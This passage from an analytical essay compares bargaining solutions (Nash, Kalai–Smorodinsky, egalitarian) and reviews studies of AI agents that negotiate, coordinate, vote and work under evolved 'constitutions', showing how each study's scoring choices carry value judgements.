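| Nash | The largest product of gains over disagreement | 70% | 6.5, 2.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each party's best possible gain | 56% | 5.8, 2.9 |
| Egalitarian | The largest minimum gain | 14% | 3.7, 3.7 |

All four select Pareto-optimal outcomes, and all four are impartial, meaning that if the firms swapped positions they would swap payoffs. They differ on three other axioms:

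- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all of one party's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which deal or lottery the rule selects. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy this.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an option that the rule did not select doesn't change the selection. (Arrow's condition has the same name but concerns changes in voters' rankings.) The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this, because it depends on each party's best possible gain even when nobody will get it.
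- **Monotonicity:** if a deal improves for one party and nothing else changes, nobody ends up worse off. Only the egalitarian solution satisfies this, and only where an equal split is efficient.

Nash proved in 1950 that his solution is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, impartial, scale-invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives. The warehouses show how the proof works. Scale invariance allows us to divide Ash's payoffs by 6.5 and Birch's by 2.6. The 70% lottery is then worth (1, 1), North about (1.23, 0.77) and South about (0.46, 1.54), and each pair adds up to 2. In a larger problem where the firms could divide 2 units however they liked, their positions would be identical, so an impartial and Pareto-optimal rule would have to select (1, 1). The warehouse problem is this larger problem with some options removed. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence requires the rule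 to select it here too.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected in 1975 to the independence axiom. Suppose North becomes worth 2.5 to Birch instead of 2. The product is now largest when the agents choose North for certain, so Birch's payoff falls from 2.6 to 2.5 because one of its options improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Birch's payoff rises from 2.9 to 3.1. But if North had improved only for Ash, from 8 to 16, the same solution would have lowered Birch's payoff from 2.9 to 2.8.

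Mathematicians can tell the firms which axioms each solution violates but, as with voting rules, they can't prove which violation is the most unfair.

### Multiplying by five

The payoffs in such problems usually come from choices between lotteries. If Birch values North at 2 and South at 4, it is indifferent between getting North for certain and a 50% chance of South with a 50% chance of failure. The numbers 10 and 20 would describe the same preferences.

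Multiplying Birch's payoffs by five therefore doesn't change what Birch would choose. But North now gives payoffs of (8, 10) and South gives (3, 20), so the sum switches to favouring South, by 23 to 18, and the minimum switches to favouring North, by 8 to 3. The Nash product becomes five times as large for every lottery, so the lottery that maximises it still gives North a 70% chance. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery doesn't change either.

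To use the sum or the minimum, a modeller needs to know how much a unit of Birch's utility matters compared with a unit of Ash's. This is an interpersonal comparison of utility, and it can't be worked out from their choices between lotteries. Other facts may help. If Birch will go bankrupt without a warehouse and Ash merely wants a shorter commute for its drivers, most people would say that Birch has more at stake, but they would find it harder to say whether it has three times as much or ten times.

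The problem is more practical with AI agents because developers often train an agent to maximise a numerical reward whose scale they can choose. If a marketplace picked deals by adding up agents' reported rewards, Birch could get South by multiplying its agent's rewards by five. The marketplace could count dollars instead, which are harder to rescale, but it would then give a dollar the same weight whether it went to a profitable chain or a family firm about to close.

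Even *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, which is careful about these choices, relies on a common scale at one point. It compares two equilibria with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11), and calls the second unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would rank it higher. The argument is that (1, 11) should count the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). But if the second player's payoffs are multiplied by twenty, the equilibria become (15, 200) and (1, 220), and the second has the larger sum.

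Nash's solution avoids interpersonal comparisons of utility by ignoring the information they would provide. Suppose two people divide $100. One is indifferent to risk, and the other is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the money. Maximising the Nash product gives the cautious person about $33 and the other about $67. People with few savings often have good reason to be cautious, so the formula tends to give them less. A modeller who recommends it because it makes no comparisons is still recommending that people with few savings tend to get less.

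*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) goes further and uses no utilities. A mediator learns only the direction in which each agent most wants to move the decision, and also takes account of how far each agent is from its preferred state. This works when the agents' scales are unrelated. But it uses distance as the common unit, and one agent may be worse off than another that is equally far from its preferred state.

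### When agents trained on different principles meet

*Normative Disagreement*, by Julian Stastny and colleagues, appears to be the first paper to set out this problem for agents that learn. In its scenario, two companies train agents separately, each using a welfare function it considers fair, and then release them to bargain. Normative disagreement is disagreement over the principle for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Even if both companies want to cooperate, the talks about the warehouse fail if one agent insists on the largest sum and the other on the largest minimum.

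Stastny and colleagues tested this in four simple games. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each had one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, each player has a colour, and it earns 1 for any coin it collects but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. The other two games were bargaining problems. In one, a repeated game resembling the warehouse problem, the players had to match each other's choice but preferred different matches. In the other, a modified Coin Game, the players could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefited one player more. Letting the other player sometimes take a coin alone made the payoffs more equal but reduced their total.

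Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. In the first, LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns, and nobody specifies a welfare function. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, each agent learns one policy that maximises a given welfare function and another that it switches to when the other agent defects, to punish it. The researchers gave some tit-for-tat agents the sum of the two agents' payoffs to maximise, and others that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

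In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained as a pair if both had maximised the same welfare function, and much worse if they had maximised different ones. Some tit-for-tat agents in the modified Coin Game treated a partner's pursuit of equality as defection and punished it.

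The evidence for LOLA in the modified Coin Game is weaker. Nearly all those agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and the researchers labelled some utilitarian because they were a little closer to the utilitarian outcome. All the agents were also small programs that knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas companies' agents generally won't know this about each other.

Stastny and colleagues needed a way to score cooperation before they could report that it fell. They couldn't use a single welfare function, because agents following a different one would have seemed to fail. So they calculated how close each outcome came to the best possible value of each welfare function used in the experiment, and kept the highest figure. An outcome scores 100% if it is the best possible by any of these functions.

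This is a sensible solution, but it moves the value judgement to the choice of list. Suppose we score the warehouse outcomes with a list containing the sum and the minimum. North and the egalitarian lottery both score 100%. The Nash lottery scores 91%, because its sum is 9.1 out of a possible 10 and it scores lower on the minimum. Adding the Nash product to the list would raise the Nash lottery's score to 100%, even though the agents did nothing differently.

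### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed an agent that can follow more than one norm. Their norm-adaptive version of tit-for-tat has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If it detects that its partner is following a different function, it picks again from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that no function on the list explains. In the repeated matching game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no function.

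A partner can exploit this flexibility. If Ash's agent accepts either the sum or the minimum and Birch's accepts only the minimum, the agents will settle on the minimum. Birch therefore benefits from sending an agent with a short list. Ash has the same incentive, and if both firms act on it, their agents will fail to agree.

A short proof in the paper shows that better programming can't remove this trade-off. Suppose Ash's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to North, while Birch's plays its part in one that leads to South. Ash can't get more than 3. If it could, it would gain by switching strategies in the South equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Birch can't get more than 2. Together they get at most 5, compared with 7 for South and 10 for North. An agent that does better than this against partners with different norms isn't playing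 an equilibrium strategy, so some partner can take advantage of it.

A company deciding how flexible to make its agent must weigh the risk of failed talks against the risk of poor terms. A modeller can estimate both risks given evidence about which other agents the company's agent will meet. But a company that values equality on principle may refuse to add the sum to its agent's list, even if adding it would benefit the company.

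### Language models with stated principles

Researchers have since given language models different principles through written instructions. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents divide a hospital's three intensive-care beds and two ventilators among eight patients over three rounds of debate. One agent received documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's view that the worst-off should come first. The other received either no framework or instructions to put certain demographic groups ahead of clinical need.

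Some of the agreed allocations met fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. But even agents with an explicit framework did not consistently maximise the corresponding welfare function. So a company that tells its agent to put the worst-off first may not know which principle the agent will follow. The models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were well behind the best available by 2026, and newer ones may follow a framework more closely.

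Chaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a universally fair agreement to Arrow's theorem. That is a stretch, because the theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, while their welfare functions use numerical utilities that can be compared across patients. Adding up these utilities ranks every allocation consistently without letting any one patient dictate the result. The difficulty in the hospital is that several such rules are available and they rank allocations differently.

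In other experiments, researchers have to decide what counts as a good bargain. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but had trouble making deals that were both efficient and equitable. The paper expresses each side's gain as a fraction of the largest possible total, and counts a deal as "fair-and-efficient" if the product of the two fractions is at least 0.20. By that standard, an efficient deal that gives one side 72% of the gains and the other 28% is fair. Raising the threshold to 0.24 would exclude anything more unequal than 60–40, and the same deals would then make each model's results look worse.

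Reporting only the total gain avoids setting such a boundary but can hide how the parties bargained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that parties could behave very differently and still reach similar totals. People made concessions for the sake of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and agents programmed to maximise their gains rejected many.

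*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) claims that a system can separate complying with norms from maximising welfare. It argues that training alone can't make agents comply reliably, so a separate part should enforce the norms while the agent runs. This may be good engineering, because an operator could then change one part without retraining the other. But the operator would still have to define an equitable deal for one part and choose a welfare function for the other.

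### Predicting the bargain from convention

A modeller who wants to avoid choosing a principle could try to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. People often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Two people who will win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100. If one warehouse were halfway between the two firms, their agents might both name it for that reason.

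In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on such games. The models often coordinated at least as well as people, but did worse where the focal point depended on culture. In one set of questions, they tended to choose the central option where people followed other cues. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then picked the first item on a randomly ordered list.

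Aharon and colleagues used a bargaining game in which two players separately decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both pay a penalty. Any division they agree on is an equilibrium, so a game with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria. The researchers paired two sizes of GPT-oss with students' recorded choices. Both sizes earned about 28.5 on average, but the students earned 32.0 with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller. The bargain therefore depends on which model takes part, and a forecast based on human conventions could be badly wrong.

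A language model's forecast may also include unintended norms. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models on how well they predicted about 10,000 human decisions in repeated games. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to give answers people approve of. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining. In one-shot games, which have no history to respond to, the further-trained versions predicted better about four times as often as the base models.

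Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training moves predictions towards behaviour people endorse and away from things they actually do, such as retaliating. If an analyst asks an ordinary chatbot what split two firms will accept, its forecast may therefore be closer to what they should accept.

Evolutionary models predict conventions by showing which strategies spread when successful ones are copied. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes one such model by Martin Nowak and colleagues (2000), in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Fair offers can evolve if proposers can find out which deals the responder has accepted before, because a reputation for accepting little then attracts low offers. A marketplace designer still has to choose between a fair convention and an unfair one, because deciding whether agents can see each other's past deals helps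 determine which develops.

A firm that wants agreement has a reason to follow a convention once it exists. If nearly every agent splits gains equally, the firm's agent should do the same. This advice is about how to reach agreement, not which split is fair, and it would be equally good if nearly every agent gave the buyer 90% of the gains.

### Letting bargaining power decide

Modellers could also leave the division to the parties. Supporters of this approach can argue that nobody has to accept a deal that makes them worse off, and that any other rule imposes an outsider's view of fairness on the parties.

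Game theory has a good account of where bargaining power comes from. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns making offers, and the gain they are dividing shrinks with each delay. The more patient party gets more. If the gain is $40 and both parties value a dollar next round at 90 cents now, the one who makes the first offer gets $21.05. If the other party values that dollar at only 80 cents, the first gets $28.57. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also cites eBay data in which patient and experienced traders got better terms.

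*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that play in this kind of game converges to Nash's solution, and also calls that solution a "normative benchmark" for agents. Nash's solution can predict what two self-interested parties will agree on, but a correct prediction doesn't make the agreement fair.

The difference between predicting a bargain and recommending one is clearest when one party can make threats. Suppose Ash finds a way to ensure that failed talks leave Birch with a payoff of −1 instead of 0. The Nash solution then raises the chance of North from 70% to 95%, and Birch's payoff falls from 2.6 to 2.1. This is plausible as a prediction, but recommending it would reward Ash for threatening to harm Birch. To avoid this, the modeller would need to decide which threats should count when setting the disagreement point, and that requires a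 view about what Ash is entitled to do.

For AI agents, bargaining power can come from a line in a prompt. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, and the models agreed in 98.9% of them. The experimental design could explain part of the variation in how the models divided the gains, and the patience levels stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of that part. In Rubinstein's model, patience reflects what delay costs a firm, but a firm that urgently needs a deal can tell its AI agent to negotiate as if it were patient.

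The split of the gains also depended on which company supplied the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model kept 27% when selling to models from the other companies. A less patient firm might reasonably get less, but it is hard to see why a firm's choice of AI supplier should reduce its share.

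The argument from consent is also weaker when an agent does the consenting. The least capable models that Liang and Xu tested accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, though the best never did. Even people who look at the deals may not notice a disadvantage. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when a stronger model sold to a weaker one and $18.63 when both were strong. Anthropic reports that participants nevertheless gave almost identical ratings to deals by the stronger model (4.05) and the weaker (4.06), on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant balanced. These deals were fair if it is enough that both sides were content with them, but not if a fair deal shouldn't depend on which model each side could afford.

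### Looking for changes that every party prefers

The remaining approach is to leave the division alone and look for changes that benefit everyone. Such changes are hard to identify when nobody knows what would happen otherwise. In the game of Chicken, two agents each choose to dare or swerve, and the worst outcome occurs when both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been in the original, however they would have played it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares finding one to choosing a game for two friends to play tomorrow without knowing which equilibrium they will reach.

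*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The second player has an extra option, to concede, which produces payoffs of (8, 0). That player would never choose it, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. But if both agents can make binding commitments and payments, they can agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" as mere words, and then carry out whatever actions and payments produce the new payoffs in this table.

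| Words chosen | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player says "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first pays 3, which turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change a player's preferences between lotteries, so each has the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. If they behave as they would have in the original game, neither is ever worse off.

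*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that games with the same structure will be played in the same way. This is reasonable for ideally rational players but doubtful for language models. A model that picks the first item on a list may behave differently when the options have new names. It may also take the risky option more often when the worst outcome is −2 instead of −9. Experimenters could test this by giving the same models both versions of a game.

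Even if the assumption holds, the agents must choose among the available improvements. In the example, they could instead keep the original payoffs and add 2 to the first player's in every case, 2 to the second player's, or 1 to each. All three are safe Pareto improvements, and choosing between them means dividing 2 units, which is a new bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld examined this in randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size. Allowing payments made improvements larger and more common but tended to make the choice between them harder to settle. The new dispute may still be much less dangerous than the old one, since the players fall back on the original game if they can't agree.

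The method is little help in choosing between the two warehouses. North and South are both possible results of the original game and both Pareto-optimal, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that no improvement of this kind exists in such cases unless the parties can pay each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes another approach, in which agents renegotiate when their usual strategies would clash. Ash and Birch could agree that if their agents named different sites, they would share a smaller building worth (3, 2). For any given pair of strategies, neither firm would lose by this agreement. But Birch's agent could then insist on South without losing anything, because it would get 2 whether it clashed or gave in. Ash's agent could likewise insist on North, because it would get 3 either way. The firms might therefore send more stubborn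 agents and end up with the smaller building, although either warehouse would have been worth more in total.

If the payoffs are in money and the firms can pay each other, there is a safe Pareto improvement. North stays at (8, 2), South becomes (6, 4), and failed talks pay (4.8, 0). The firms produce (6, 4) by using North and having Ash pay Birch 2. But Ash gets all the benefit, and by the theorem, no version can give any of it to Birch. Birch's payoff at North can't rise without lowering Ash's, and a rescaling that kept Birch's payoff there at 2 could raise one of its other two payoffs only by lowering the other.

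Birch loses no money, so by the usual definition this is a Pareto improvement. But *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) points out that what counts as a Pareto improvement changes when people care about each other's shares. If Birch competes with Ash for the same customers, it may prefer that both firms get nothing when talks fail, rather than that Ash gets 4.8.

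## What values are built into the rules that AI agents live under?

Ash and Birch could settle the terms of their warehouse once, but a large group of agents that works together every day needs standing rules. People can write these rules, the agents can vote on them, or a program can search for them. To show that one set of rules works better than another, a researcher needs a measure of success, and somebody has to choose that measure even if a program found the rules.

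### A constitution found by automated search

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for the best "constitution" for a small simulated society, meaning a list of written rules that every agent receives in its instructions. Six language-model agents live on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns, and each can see only the squares around it. Three of them need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. On each turn an agent can move, gather, deposit, send a message, give something away, rest, steal or attack. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six survive.

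The search maximised this score:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average share of the two projects that the agents complete. V is the share of agents alive at the end. C is the number of aggressive acts divided by ten, capped at 1. Because V can't exceed one third, S can't exceed 0.6.

The search started from a constitution that instructed agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. Over 30 rounds, a language model rewrote promising constitutions and the program tested each new version in two simulations. The program kept three separate populations of constitutions and copied the best from each to another every five rounds, so that a single mediocre idea could not dominate.

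The winning constitution has seven rules, ranked by priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit any resource their team needs. The others require them to deposit more than their lowest-ranked teammate, gather when empty-handed, head for whatever the team lacks most, share any surplus, announce only rich finds, and never attack or steal unless attacked. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the starting constitution, one based on Anthropic's principles of being helpful, harmless and honest, and one Claude wrote in a single attempt. The last column below uses invented weights of 0.1 for productivity, 0.3 for survival and 0.6 for conflict.

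| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Published score | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 0.130 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 0.097 |
| Found by search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.191 |

In the simulation, agents under the winning constitution deposited far more and talked far less. Messages and gifts made up 0.9% of their actions, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. Kumar and colleagues call S a "Societal Stability Score", but it mostly rewards output, and few people would call a society stable if it eliminated its least productive member every ten turns. They say the survival term reflects Rawls's concern for the worst-off. But a rule that protected the weakest agent would not raise this term, because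 the Overseer would eliminate another agent instead.

The paper also defines success as completing both projects with at least one survivor on each team, a condition the formula leaves out. None of the winning constitution's ten runs met this definition, because they scored between 0.550 and 0.570, and a peaceful run that completed both projects would have scored 0.6.

The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the published rules. Each agent gathers one unit per turn, and the eliminations leave the six agents with 180 turns between them, but the projects need 300 units. Productivity could not exceed 60% even if the agents only gathered. Either the simulation differed from its description or the paper calculates productivity in a way it doesn't explain, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

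### Changing the weights and changing the measure

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that any particular welfare function requires value judgements. They tried 27 combinations of weights to check how much the weights mattered, and the winning constitution always beat the helpful, harmless and honest one, which always beat sabotage. But any positive weights would give this order, because each of these constitutions does at least as well as the next on all three parts of the score.

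The rank of Claude's constitution depends on how conflict and productivity are weighted, because it led to more output than the helpful, harmless and honest rules but also more aggression. It ranks below them when conflict is weighted more than about 2.3 times as heavily as productivity, as in the illustrative column.

The winning constitution stays first under any choice of positive weights, but it can fall to second if the score measures something different. Suppose the score gave productivity a weight of 0.5 and the share of actions spent on messages and gifts a weight of 0.6 (again, invented figures). The helpful, harmless and honest rules would then score 0.52 on these two parts, and the winning constitution would score 0.46. This would be an odd way to judge a building site, and many of the messages only announced where an agent was going. It would be more reasonable for a residents'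 meeting, where people may want to be heard as well as to reach a decision.

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a language model designs campaigns of persuasive messages to make 80 simulated agents cooperate. One version has no restrictions. A second bans campaigns that use fear, exaggeration or misleading claims. A third, the "governed" version, also favours gentler campaigns and weakens their effect. The unrestricted version produces the most cooperation but ranks last on the researchers' "Ethical Cooperation Score", which multiplies cooperation by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness. In the last two columns below, cooperation is squared or cubed before the multiplication to give it more influence on the score.

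| Version | Cooperation | Published ethical score | With cooperation squared (illustrative) | With cooperation cubed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.873 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.491 |
| Bans only | 0.802 | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.472 |
| Governed | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.571 | 0.439 |

Each version ranks first in one of the three ethical columns. De Curtò and de Zarzà say that their multiplicative form correctly reflects which outcome is ethically superior, and they list "cooperation is not inherently desirable without governance" as their central empirical finding. That statement is a value judgement. Many people would agree with it, but the simulation can't establish it because it is already built into the score.

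The components of the score also depend on how they are defined. The simulation calculates an agent's autonomy as 1 minus a multiple of its exposure to persuasion. The governed version reduces exposure by design, so its higher autonomy is largely built in. Fairness is based on the gap in exposure between well-connected and poorly connected agents, which is smallest under governance. But the Gini coefficient for exposure, which measures inequality relative to the average, is highest under governance, at 0.254 compared with 0.198 for the unrestricted version. Whether governance is fairer therefore depends on whether absolute or relative differences in exposure matter more.

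A simple ban can raise the same question. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Position* (2025), two firms choose AI models to negotiate for them, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, each firm gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first firm gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The ban succeeds by the paper's measure, the sum of payoffs, which rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but it fails if the measure is the smallest payoff, which falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the problem and suggest that platforms could require that nobody ends up worse off.

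### Agents that make their own laws

In these simulations, researchers or a search program supplied the rules. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a separation of powers in which agents belonging to different owners make their own laws, software carries them out, and humans judge violations. The laws are smart contracts, programs that enforce their own terms. They run on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant can rewrite.

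A law begins as a proposal for dividing up some work, which at least five agents must sponsor. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then rank all the proposals. The Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories, picks the winner if at least 60% of agents take part. Software checks the winning proposal against the constitution before it takes effect. Agents then bid for the tasks. If an agent misbehaves, a panel of humans can freeze it or take its owner's deposit.

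Ruan and Zhang claim that this can align the group with human intentions "without top-down rules", but their design contains many such rules. Humans write the constitution and the procedures for legislating, and agents can't change either. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge as a limitation that agents control what work gets done but not the rules by which they are evaluated.

One of those human rules is the formula for choosing between bids. By default, a bid's score is 60% quality, which is the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills fit, and 40% price, which is the share of the budget it would save. Suppose an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids $80 for a $100 task, and a newcomer with the starting reputation of 0.5 bids $40. If both have the right skills, the established agent wins by 0.62 to 0.54. If the two weights were swapped, the newcomer would win by 0.56 to 0.48.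 The weights, which the agents can't vote on, therefore affect how easily newcomers can find work.

Ruan and Zhang plan to compare four versions of the system, from no rules to the full design, with 200 agents over 200 rounds, and to run a second experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents. For n agents, they predict that the cost of governance will follow G(n) = a·n^α, with α below 1, and its benefit to production B(n) = b·n^β, with β above 1. If so, doubling the number of agents would less than double the cost and more than double the benefit. They expect the benefit to overtake the cost between 20 and 50 agents, and would consider the prediction refuted if it took more than 80 agents.

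The exponents α and β don't depend on the units of measurement, but the break-even point does. The paper measures governance overhead by how often it delays a round, and somebody has to decide how much output a delay is worth. Suppose α is 0.8, β is 1.2 and a is four times b. Governance then breaks even at 32 agents, as predicted. If delays matter twice as much to the owners, a is eight times b and the break-even point rises to 181. The same simulation would then refute the prediction. (These figures are illustrative.)

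The paper's only results so far come from a pilot with five agents, which the researchers used to check that the experiment was feasible. The paper projects that the system's treasury would run a deficit, taking in $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700, until humans adjusted the fees.

Ruan and Zhang have at least published their criteria before running the experiment. They will count the experiment as a success if the full system completes more than 80% of its milestones and the version without rules completes fewer than 40%, if agents obey contracts more often than written instructions, and if at least two of the four predictions about scale hold. They will also record how many dissenting proposals reach the ballot, but the experiment can succeed even if none do.

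### Voting, consensus and the answer key

Rules for how agents reach a joint decision seem easier to test, because researchers can give the agents questions with known answers. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents debate exam-style questions. In the voting versions, the agents discussed each question and then voted on the proposed answers. In the consensus versions, they talked until a majority, two thirds or all of them agreed on one answer, depending on the version.

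With a small Llama 3 model, voting was on average 13.2 percentage points more accurate than consensus on reasoning tasks. Most of this difference came from murder mysteries, on which voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. On one of the other two reasoning tests, the difference was only 0.2 points. On knowledge tests, consensus was on average 2.8 points more accurate. These averages leave out approval voting, in which agents can vote for as many answers as they like. Agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the debates that used approval voting ended without a decision.

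The best way for agents to reach a decision may also depend on the size of the models. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, found that consensus generally beat voting for larger models, while voting was significantly better for small ones. The paper suggests that small models tend to adopt the first or most popular argument even when it is wrong, and that larger models are better at correcting each other.

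Accuracy can be used to rank the methods here because there is an answer key. Everyone involved wants the right answer, so nobody needs to decide whose answer should count for more. But other measures can rank the methods differently. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, which matters to anyone paying for the computing. Consensus was also better at recognising questions that the text didn't answer, so it may suit users who would rather get no answer than a confident wrong one.

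The nine households' vote on heating has no correct answer to score against, because each agent only reports what its household wants. If a researcher defined the correct temperature as the Borda winner, or as the one with the highest total satisfaction, and then measured how often each method chose it, the result would depend on the principle behind that definition, which is what the households disagree about.

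The same behaviour can be a success in one setting and a failure in another. If an agent in a quiz changes its answer because another agent finds a mistake in it, the debate has worked. If an agent representing a household that wants 18°C switches to 22°C because the other agents keep repeating their arguments, it has failed to represent that household. A consensus method that encourages agents to give way could therefore do well on exam questions but represent people badly.

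In these cases, researchers can still measure how long a decision takes, how many households dislike it and whether agents abandon their instructions. They can also check the factual parts of a dispute, such as what each temperature would cost. But these findings don't determine how much weight to give a household that loses the vote.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed". Norms discovered this way may still carry values. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that agents can develop values through their interactions. For example, a decentralised group might embody resistance to monopolies of power.

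The best evidence that rules can form without anyone writing them comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four language models tested, the whole population settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

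Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference on their first move. To find out why, the researchers studied games with only two letters. By an agent's third interaction, swapping the letters in its history changed how often it chose the corresponding letter. In one case, an agent chose one letter 85% of the time but, after the swap, chose the other only 45% of the time. A small asymmetry like this can grow as agents learn from each other.

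So a convention can emerge that no person or agent selected for the group. But the researchers chose options that were equally good for everyone and rewarded only matching. Suppose the options were "the buyer pays for returns" and "the seller pays for returns". If the agents behaved the same way, they might settle on the first without any of them having judged it fair. Buyers would still have to pay, and by the experiment's measure the agents would have coordinated perfectly.

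The designers of the evolved constitution had more influence over the rules. They created an Overseer that eliminates agents for depositing too little, and they gave output half the weight in the score. The rule "Deposit first" helps agents both avoid elimination and score well on output. If the Overseer had eliminated the agents that gave away the least, the search would probably have found a different first rule.

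They also gave the search hints that Claude didn't get. In the instructions for rewriting a constitution, they asked whether its rules were specific enough and in the best order, and whether agents were wasting turns. The winning constitution has specific rules in a strict order, and the paper credits it with eliminating wasted turns. Kumar and colleagues say Claude knew the objective, but their prompt didn't mention the score. In the prompt, they also told Claude that agents could carry only one resource at a time, although elsewhere in the paper agents have unlimited capacity. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that search finds rules a capable model would miss.

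### What such experiments can establish

A defender of neutrality can accept all this and reply that the experiments still show which rules produce which effects. Under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, agents took an average of 3.2 turns to deposit a resource after gathering it, compared with 1.1 under the winning constitution. This is a descriptive claim about the simulation, and people who reject the score can still use it. Someone who values discussion can learn how much it might reduce output. Because Kumar and colleagues published productivity, survival and conflict separately, anyone can recalculate the scores with different weights.

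This is a good reply for experiments that compare a fixed set of rules. But the winning constitution differs from the helpful, harmless and honest one in the number, order and content of its rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Testing the same constitution with and without "deposit first" would show that rule's effect more clearly.

The reply is weaker for an automated search, because the score also determines which rules readers see. Kumar and colleagues list a constitution called "Altruistic Helper" among their failures. It scored 0.22 because agents gave resources to each other instead of depositing them. A search that rewarded generosity might have refined it for another 20 rounds, but readers can't rescore versions that the program never wrote.

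Researchers could deal with this by running the search several times, each with a different score, and publishing the best constitution from each. Kumar and colleagues put the cost of a run at $50 to $100 in fees, so even a small team could afford several. An operator who cared about both output and generosity could then see how much of one they would have to give up for the other.

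## Who decides whose views count, and with what authority?

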